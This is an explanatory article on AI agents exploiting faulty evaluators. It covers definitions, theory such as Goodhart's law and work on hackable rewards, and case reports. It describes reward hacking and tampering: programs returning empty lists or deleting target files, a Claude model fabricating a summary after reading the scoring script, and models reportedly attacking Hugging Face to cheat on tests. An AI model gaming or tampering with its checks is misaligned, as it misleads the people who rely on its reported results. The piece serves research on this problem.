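# AI agents optimising faulty evaluators, and the effort this misdirects

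## What an evaluator is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. An evaluator, also called a grader, scorer or verifier, is whatever turns the agent's work into a score. It may be a suite of tests, a scoring script, a reward function (a formula that assigns a number to each situation) or a second model acting as judge. The evaluator stands in for the judgement of the people who set the task. For example, software developers treat passing unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) as a sign that the code works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists passing unit tests among the proxies that only partly track human aims.

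A score can rise without the work improving. This can happen because the people who set the task stated the goal badly, because the scoring code has a bug, or because the agent is wrong about what the code checks. These faults need different repairs, since rewording the goal won't fix a bug and an agent can misread code that has no bugs.

### How a score steers an agent

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the evaluator returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The number is the algorithm's only information about the task. If the evaluator gives faulty behaviour a high score, training can therefore turn that behaviour into a habit, which the agent may keep when the evaluator is gone.

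A score can also guide a search that involves no learning. GenProg, an automatic software repair tool, takes a buggy program and a suite of tests and breeds variants of the program. According to *ARJA* (2017), a paper on a repair tool for Java, GenProg deletes, replaces or inserts statements, combines edits from different variants, and stops when a variant passes every test or the search reaches some other limit. A variant's score is the number of tests it passes, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that a higher score makes a variant likely to have more offspring. A gap in the tests can mislead the search even if only one variant among thousands passes because of it.

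In the remaining setting, a single run, the agent's parameters stay fixed and the score affects it through what it reads. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a coding task of this kind in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The model gets a problem description and three attempts, and after each attempt it sees the expected and actual output of every unit test. In GenProg, a variant exploits a fault by chance and survives, whereas a language model in a single run can work out from the feedback where the fault lies, though it can also guess wrong.

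### Four layers, with a sorting function as the example

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers. Four descriptions of the job are now in play.

The intended task is what the person wants: the same numbers, each as often as it came in, from smallest to largest. The written specification is the task and the success criterion as stated in words or formulas, and it may say only that the output must be in ascending order. The implemented evaluator is the code that in fact produces the score, say a loop that compares each number in the output with the next one. The believed evaluator is that code as the agent takes it to be, going by the prompt, the feedback or a look at the file. ("Belief" is shorthand for whatever picture of the check fits the agent's reasoning and actions.)

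An empty list passes a test that checks only order, since it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a buggy sorting program with tests of this kind, and according to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program skip the sorting and always return an empty list. This was a false pass, meaning that the evaluator accepted work that does not do the intended task.

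Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function (the score in an evolutionary search). That is right if the researchers thought order was the only criterion. If they also meant to check the contents but forgot to code it, the specification was sound and the fault was in the test script. GenProg would have produced the same useless program in both cases.

A fuller check is easy to write but also easy to get slightly wrong. *Correctness Attraction* (2016), a study of how software behaves under small disturbances, tested the sorting algorithm Quicksort on three conditions: the output is in order, it contains every element of the input, and it contains nothing that wasn't in the input. An empty list now fails, but a function that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 meets all three conditions if they are read literally, because both distinct numbers are still there.

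Small changes to the example produce the other errors.

Suppose the written specification requires ascending order, but the evaluator's loop for comparing adjacent numbers stops one pair too early. The output 1, 2, 5, 3 then passes even though it violates the specification. Rewording the specification would not prevent this false pass, because the bug is in the evaluator's code.

Suppose the function is correct but rearranges the list it received instead of returning a new one, which the request didn't rule out. A test that checks only the returned value rejects the function because it returns nothing. This is a false fail, where the evaluator rejects work that does the intended task. The agent can recover by returning the list, if it works out what went wrong.

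Sometimes an error in the evaluator makes the task impossible. Suppose a test for a sorting program checks that each number is less than the next, when it should check "less than or equal", and one test case is the list 2, 1, 2. The correct answer, 1, 2, 2, fails because the second 2 is not larger than the first, so no correct program can pass. The agent can stop and report the contradiction. It can also drop the repeated number, write a special case for that input, or edit the test. Experimenters build such tasks on purpose, because an agent can pass every test only by illegitimate means. *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses tasks of this type from an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, to study what makes an agent stop, escalate or keep going. It treats persistence after legitimate options have run out as a central precursor to searching for a loophole.

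The last step, from the implemented to the believed evaluator, can fail even when the test is perfect. An agent that mistakes a complete check for an order-only check may hand in an empty list and score nothing. An agent that wrongly suspects a hidden time limit may spend an hour making a correct function faster. Experimenters can also set the belief themselves. In one multiple-choice task, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the model that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and recorded whether it chose that answer. In another, a data-entry task, one of the files meant to describe a piece of work was empty. In a transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 notices the gap and reads the scoring script, which brings its believed evaluator into line with the implemented one. Seeing that the script checks only format, it makes up a summary of an article that does not exist.

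This layer has a counterpart in theory. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a set of parameters. One value of Θ gives the intended reward function and another gives the implemented one. To model an agent that does not know its reward function, they treat Θ as a hidden random variable. The agent can learn about Θ only from past states, actions and rewards.

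### Names for the faults and for the behaviour

Misspecification means that the written specification fails to capture the intended task, and mis-implementation means that the evaluator departs from that specification. Both are faults in the evaluator, and either can exist unnoticed before any agent is evaluated.

In specification gaming, an agent meets the literal criterion without achieving the intended result. In reward hacking, it gets a high score in a way the evaluator's designers did not intend. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring process itself.

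The empty list is both specification gaming and reward hacking. The output 1, 2, 5, 3, which gets past the short loop, is also reward hacking, but it does not meet the literal criterion, so on a strict reading it is not specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues describe another GenProg example, which involves tampering. Programs scored well if their output was close to the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

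Researchers define "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as two names for one thing. It sorts cases by what needs fixing, which is either a flawed reward or, where the reward is reasonable, a glitch in the environment, and it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for cases where the agent exploits the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism, such as the program that runs the tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function, including after training.

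Everitt and colleagues do not count "gaming" a reward function as tampering. Their definition requires the agent to influence the reward process, either by changing the implemented reward function or by corrupting the information that reaches it. In the sorting case, rewriting the test so that it always reports success would change the function, and swapping the output file for a prepared one before the script reads it would corrupt the information. Handing in an empty list would do neither. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) similarly distinguishes overwriting tests or deleting their assertions from producing answers that meet a verifier's faulty criterion for correctness. The distinction is useful in practice because locking the test files stops an agent from overwriting them but does not stop it from handing in an empty list.

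### DeepMind's terms of 2018 and 2020

Much of this vocabulary comes from DeepMind, which has used two schemes that do not quite match.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Under specification, they distinguished between ideal, design and revealed specifications. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the three with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its place in reasonable time without anything breaking. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, such as a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed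 specification is what the robot actually does.

The ideal specification corresponds to the intended task. The design specification covers both the written specification and the implemented evaluator, so a badly chosen criterion and a typing error in the test both count as faults in it. The revealed specification has no equivalent among the four layers, because it is observed behaviour. If a sorting function returns an empty list, that behaviour does not show whether the agent knew the test was weak, thought an empty list was wanted, or had no view.

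*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It uses "specification" very broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. In one example, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The paper still calls this task misspecified, because the designers had made false assumptions about the simulated physics. It also counts reward tampering as specification gaming, whereas the 2018 scheme placed tampering in the gap between the design and the revealed specification.

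There is a good argument for using "misspecification" broadly. An agent can exploit anything the designers took for granted, and to the agent, the formula and the machine that runs it are one system. But an engineer repairing a sorting test needs to know whether the criterion or the code is wrong, and the broad term doesn't distinguish between them, so the narrower terms are better for that purpose.

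### Following a faulty evaluator in good faith

An agent can exploit any of these faults without trying to cheat. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they learn nothing if it is all they are rewarded for, so researchers train them on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues remark that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable and were maximising the only feedback they had.

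A language model can be in the same position for a different reason, since it can read the request and still misjudge it. Given the sorting test that rejects repeated numbers, an agent may conclude that the user wants duplicates removed, write a function that removes them, say so in its report and pass. The user gets the wrong function, but the agent wasn't looking for a loophole. Another agent may see that the test is broken and remove the duplicates anyway, without telling the user, because that earns the score. Both agents write the same code, so a reviewer needs the instructions, the agent's reasoning and what it disclosed to tell the two cases apart.

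Definitions based only on the outcome do not make this distinction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. In their coding task, one unit test expects a wrong output, and any solution that passes all the tests counts as gaming, even if the model mistook the incorrect test for a clarification. The task reduces this problem by giving the model a command to submit nothing if it notices a mistake. Their data-entry task has a stricter definition of gaming, which excludes answers that admit the description is missing. The gaming rate from the coding task may therefore include some honest misreadings. The number of misreadings depends on how clearly the prompt ranked the description above the tests.

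### Whose effort goes astray

Misdirected effort is time, computation or research spent on raising a score without advancing the intended task. An agent misdirects its own effort when, for example, it attempts an impossible test, tunes for a time limit that does not exist or hunts for the scoring script. This effort can extend well beyond the task. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to Rogero, they apparently did so to cheat on the tests they had been set.

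Researchers misdirect their own effort when they trust a faulty evaluator's score. The team that trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The problem was obvious on video, but the score alone would have suggested a superhuman racer. In a geophysics project that Lehman and colleagues describe, an evolutionary search for underground rock layouts produced very high scores, which delighted the experimenters until an expert in seismic data looked at the layouts and found them absurd.

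The two kinds of loss, wasted computation and wrong conclusions, can occur separately. Returning an empty list takes an agent almost no computation, yet a team that ranks repair tools by tests passed could put the tool that does it at the top and spend months developing it further. An agent can also spend a day of computation on an impossible task without misleading anyone, because it fails and the log records why. Researchers can protect their conclusions with a held-out test, which the agent neither sees nor trains on. Such a test would expose the empty list, but the day of computation would still be wasted.

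## What theory predicts when the score is wrong

Random errors in a score mostly slow an agent's progress. Errors the agent can produce on demand are worse, because training selects for them. Simple arithmetic shows both effects. Four theoretical papers cover which rewards are safe to maximise, how much harm a faulty one can do, and whether an agent could find out that its reward is wrong.

### Errors that fall at random

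Let p be the true success rate, the share of an agent's outputs that do the intended task. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect outputs that pass, and b the false-fail rate, the share of correct outputs that fail. Correct outputs add p(1 − b) to the measured pass rate and incorrect ones add (1 − p)a, which gives

measured pass rate = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. An agent that is right 30% of the time then passes 27.5% of the time. If it improves to 40%, its pass rate rises to 35%, so the measured gain is 7.5 points instead of ten. A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate from the measured pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates to correct the rewards during training.

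The factor 1 − a − b is the gap between the pass rate of correct outputs, 1 − b, and that of incorrect ones, a. Training depends on this gap. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models on checkable tasks, the model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a = 5% and b = 20%, correct answers pass 75 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and most updates favour correct answers. If both rates are 45%, the gap is 10 percentage points, and most of the score differences within a group are due to chance. If a + b = 1, the gap is zero, and the measured pass rate equals a however good the agent is. If a + b is greater than 1, incorrect answers pass more often than correct ones, so training makes the agent worse.

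Impossible tasks are always at or beyond this limit. No correct output passes, so b = 1 and the gap is −a. Training then rewards only illegitimate outputs, if any can pass. If none can, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the average course of GRPO training. If x is the share of incorrect answers to a question, then

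rate of change of x = −η · (1 − a − b)/σ · x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores. As long as the gap is positive, x falls towards zero, so in this model noise delays learning without lowering the final accuracy. The last factor makes progress slow when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. A model that never gives a correct answer never improves, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. False fails also draw out the final stage: without them the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² after t steps, and with them only in proportion to 1/t.

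Rad and colleagues saw the predicted reversal when they trained a small coding model on deliberately corrupted rewards. But the prediction can fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters flipped 30% of the rewards, although the resulting gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its training.

### An error the agent can find

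The formula describes training well only if all incorrect outputs have about the same chance of passing. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing the format or keyword that makes an incorrect output more likely to pass.

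Suppose that 30% of an agent's outputs are correct, and the evaluator passes these 80% of the time. Another 69.9% contain ordinary errors and pass 5% of the time. The remaining 0.1% contain an error that fits a bug in the evaluator, and these pass 99% of the time. Each round multiplies the share of each kind by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. This is roughly what happens when a team repeatedly trains a model on the outputs that passed. After n rounds, the three shares are in the proportions 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ, 0.699 × 0.05ⁿ and 0.001 × 0.99ⁿ.

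| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Bug-fitting errors | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 97.3% | under 0.1% | 2.7% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 80.9% | under 0.1% | 19.1% | 83.6% |
| 27 | 48.8% | under 0.1% | 51.2% | 89.7% |
| 40 | 5.6% | under 0.1% | 94.4% | 97.9% |

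Correct work reaches about 99% by round 5, but work that fits the evaluator's bugs overtakes it at round 27. The measured pass rate never falls. A team that watched only the score would see quick progress, then a plateau at about 80%, then an apparent breakthrough.

The error formula still holds in every round, but a, the share of incorrect outputs that pass, changes. It averages 5.1% at the start, so an audit of the evaluator before training would find a comfortable gap of about 0.75. By round 3, selection has removed nearly all the ordinary errors, and bug-fitting outputs make up 92% of the incorrect ones. This raises a to 91%, which pushes a + b above 1, and the share of correct work starts to decline.

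If the bug-fitting kind starts out a hundred times rarer, the crossover moves only from round 27 to round 49. Reducing false fails delays it longer. The crossover would come at round 139 if correct work passed 95% of the time, and would never come if correct work always passed.

The calculation assumes fixed pass rates, no new kinds of output, no held-out test that would make the team stop, and a population large enough to ignore chance. In real training, the crossover can come later, because a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none that fit the bug, and selection cannot favour a kind that is absent. The crossover could also come sooner if a language model reads the test file and starts writing bug-fitting outputs on purpose.

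### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, applies this remark to misspecified goals. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

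Manheim and Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

- **Regressional:** the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers include some that were only lucky. Random evaluator errors have this effect.
- **Extremal:** optimisation leaves the range in which measure and goal went together. Among functions that a programmer would write, most of those that pass an order-only test do sort the list, but a long search also reaches the function that returns an empty list.
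- **Causal:** measure and goal go together without the measure causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A model that gets rewards for length then writes longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial:** the agent manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper assumed that its models were too weak for this and advised caution in applying its results to stronger ones.

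How badly selection goes wrong also depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest values of M come mainly from huge errors, and among those values a higher M goes with a lower G. A pass/fail test has no extreme scores, so the bug in the calculation above can cause damage only through a small advantage that compounds every round.

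### Which rewards are safe to maximise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that a designer can almost never choose a reward that cannot be hacked if the agent's behaviour can vary freely. They compare a true reward function with a proxy, the reward that the agent is trained on, over a set of policies. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy in the set to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

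Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more. A proxy that gives credit only for the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

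This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. The main theorem covers sets of policies in which the probabilities of actions can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally (unless the true reward itself scores them all equally). Even the harmless proxy for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

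The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds among only near-optimal policies, or among only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking without rating all the policies equally, provided at least two of them behave differently.

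A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, because the definition counts every reversal, including small ones and ones the agent is unlikely to find. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than that base policy.

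The theorem covers code bugs because a buggy evaluator is just another proxy for the true reward. It therefore treats a bug the same way as a badly chosen criterion. It doesn't cover an agent that is mistaken about what the evaluator checks. Such an agent is pursuing a third reward function, and doing so can lower both the proxy and the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that a loss is possible but not how large it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work this out for proxies that omit some of what the human wants. They model the world as a list of attributes, and the human wants more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and the robot's reward depends on only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise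 the robot could trade some of it for a rewarded attribute and score higher.

One example is a system that recommends content. It affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the human's utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If diversity and well-being were high at the start, utility rises for a while and then drops below its starting level.

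The loss can also be unlimited, and the paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.) Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Any optimisation method that eventually maximises an incomplete proxy then leads to utility below any chosen level. In the recommendation example the loss stays limited, because pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget of squares instead of freeing any of it.

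Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that, in their model, utility rises with the proxy if the robot keeps constant every attribute the proxy omits. Utility can also rise if the human regularly updates the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the human to keep up.

The model assumes that the reward correctly measures the attributes it includes. Suppose a bug made the system always report high engagement. Engagement would then be omitted in practice, even though the designers had included it. The robot would sacrifice engagement, diversity and well-being for revenue, and total utility would end at 10 instead of 14.1. The model also assumes that the robot knows its proxy exactly, so the robot can't waste effort on anything the proxy doesn't reward.

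### Hours as an omitted cost

An evaluator that rewards passed tests but doesn't penalise time spent omits an attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. An agent optimising for its score can waste a lot of time when some tasks are impossible.

Suppose that 22% of tasks are impossible, that every other task takes one hour, and that the agent works on each impossible task until it reaches a time limit of L hours. For every 100 tasks, the agent spends 78 hours on the possible ones and 22L hours on the impossible ones. The share of its time spent on impossible tasks is therefore 22L/(22L + 78). A limit of 1 hour gives 22%, a limit of 10 hours gives 74%, and a limit of 100 hours gives 97%. The agent passes 78% of the tasks in all three cases, so its score doesn't reflect the wasted hours.

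The result depends on the ratio of the time limit to the length of an ordinary task. With ten-hour tasks and a limit of 100 hours, impossible tasks again take 74% of the agent's time. If the limit is generous, even a few impossible tasks can take up much of that time. With one-hour tasks and a limit of 100 hours, they take half of it when only 1% of tasks are impossible. Recognising some of the impossible tasks helps surprisingly little. If ordinary tasks took one hour and the agent gave up on half of the original 22% after an hour but worked on the rest until the 100-hour limit, impossible tasks would still take 93% of its time.

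These figures assume that the agent always succeeds at possible tasks in exactly one hour, that no impossible task ends early through a false pass, and that every hour costs the same. The 22% is an input, so the calculation does not estimate how common impossible tasks are. The equal-length assumption matters most when choosing a limit, because real tasks vary in length. A shorter limit saves hours on impossible tasks but also cuts off some long tasks that the agent would have finished.

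### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent might avoid some of these losses by treating its reward as a clue to what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that a designer writes the reward with a particular training environment in mind and tends to pick one that leads to good behaviour there. In symbols,

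P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the stated reward to a probability distribution over true rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a simulated robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer never thinks of lava, which is absent from the training map but covers 5% of the new one. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. With inverse reward design, the robot can infer that the stated reward carries no information about lava, because any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training. It then plans for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible and goes around the lava. In a second version, two sensors agree about the terrain during training but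 disagree on the new map. The robot heads for the target on which both sensors agree.

The method reduced the number of runs that hit lava, even when the robot had no direct indicator of terrain type. It did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which can mistake lava for a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features, assumes a simple pattern of designer error, and makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises as well as dangerous ones.

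Inverse reward design assumes that the stated reward worked in training, which may not be true of faulty code. The order-only sorting test accepts an empty list on the training inputs too. An agent that applied inverse reward design to this test would see that the stated reward leads to empty lists in training, assume that the designer chose it for its good results there, and conclude that the designer probably wants empty lists. The method is suited to gaps that appear in new situations, but an agent using it can misread a bug that was there from the start. The method also assumes that the agent has read the stated reward correctly and knows which environment the designer had in mind.

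*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the reward was right in training. In its model, each state has a true reward and an observed one, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. The paper lists software bugs, misspecification, faulty sensors and tampering as possible causes of corruption. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The paper measures performance by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the truth.

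If nothing restricts how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every possible world has a mirror world in which good and bad states are swapped and the corruption makes all observations the same as in the original. The agent behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it cannot tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

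An agent that treats rewards as evidence can fail even under strong simplifying assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They still construct cases in which two agents do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward, and the other uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise the expected true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 0.99 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bayesian agent fails because it learns about a state's reward only by being there, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict the high reward it observes in a corrupt state.

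An agent does better if it can check one source against another. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can learn the reward of each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. A trusted reading or a majority vote then gives the true reward, and the average regret per step goes to zero. Careful human evaluations made in a safe setting could meet this condition.

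Without such a cross-check, the agent can limit how hard it optimises. A quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In the selection example above, the equivalent would be to pick at random among the outputs that pass in the first round, of which 87% are correct and only 0.4% fit the bug.

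Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four goal squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agents earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal square, their true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38 because there were fewer good squares to choose from. Results also varied widely between runs.

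This model comes closest to describing a bug in a scoring script, but it assumes that the corruption is fixed and that the agent's actions cannot change it. It also lets the agent see the observed reward of every state it visits, so the agent soon learns what the implemented evaluator rewards, even if it is badly wrong about the true reward. By contrast, a language model that writes a program for hidden tests, and gets no score until it has finished, has to guess what those tests check.

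## Case reports of faulty reward code and test scripts

Case reports show that faulty evaluators have misled real projects, and some describe how people found the fault. One well-documented case is enough to show that a mechanism is real, but researchers mostly publish the striking cases, so even a large collection can't show how common it is.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They say that most results of this kind are never published, because researchers fix the bug and move on. Such a collection leaves out faults with unmemorable results, so it makes the typical fault look more dramatic than it is. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which may have wasted the most effort.

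### Bugs in simulated worlds

In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution, a search that breeds and selects programs, to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches the aircraft's hook. Feldt wanted a fast but smooth stop, so low mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot earned a high score. But the simulator could not store very large forces, and forces above its limit sometimes rolled over to zero. Programs that braked violently enough therefore got perfect scores.

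Feldt had expected the problem to be hard, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, which left the simulator as the remaining possible source of the error. His criterion was sound, but the simulator's force calculation was wrong, so this was mis-implementation. Lehman and colleagues mention no lasting harm. The episode led Feldt to study evolution as a way of finding software bugs.

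Charles Ofria was studying populations of self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The fault took several attempts to repair.

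Ofria randomised the inputs, but the rates kept rising. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. The constant inputs were an error in implementing the test, while relying on a single measurement was a weakness in the criterion itself. Ofria could tell something was wrong because he also had the copying rates from the main population, which worked like a held-out test.

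A simulator bug can waste computation without causing a false pass. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. In a new version of their simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had disabled its main motor. The controllers compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. The arm did reach its target, so passing these controllers was correct.

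In another case, William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found a solution that broke another physical law, and the physicists left the project. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified score. It could equally count as mis-implementation if "low energy" meant low energy under real physics and the model was a faulty way of computing it.

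### A flipped brick and a somersaulting pole

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one, so they added smaller rewards for steps along the way. In one version, the agent got 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The written criterion for a grasp was that the first brick be at least 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it.

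At one stage of the design, the code calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the agent flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. They call this misspecification because they treat a high bottom face as the stated objective. The first-hand account suggests mis-implementation instead, because the criterion was a lifted brick and the code measured the lift at the wrong point. But that account is only half a sentence long and doesn't explain how the wrong point got into the code.

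Popov and colleagues mention another failure, caused by misspecified rewards rather than a coding error. The agent held on to the brick without stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The trained controller still stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, so the two faults probably wasted only design time.

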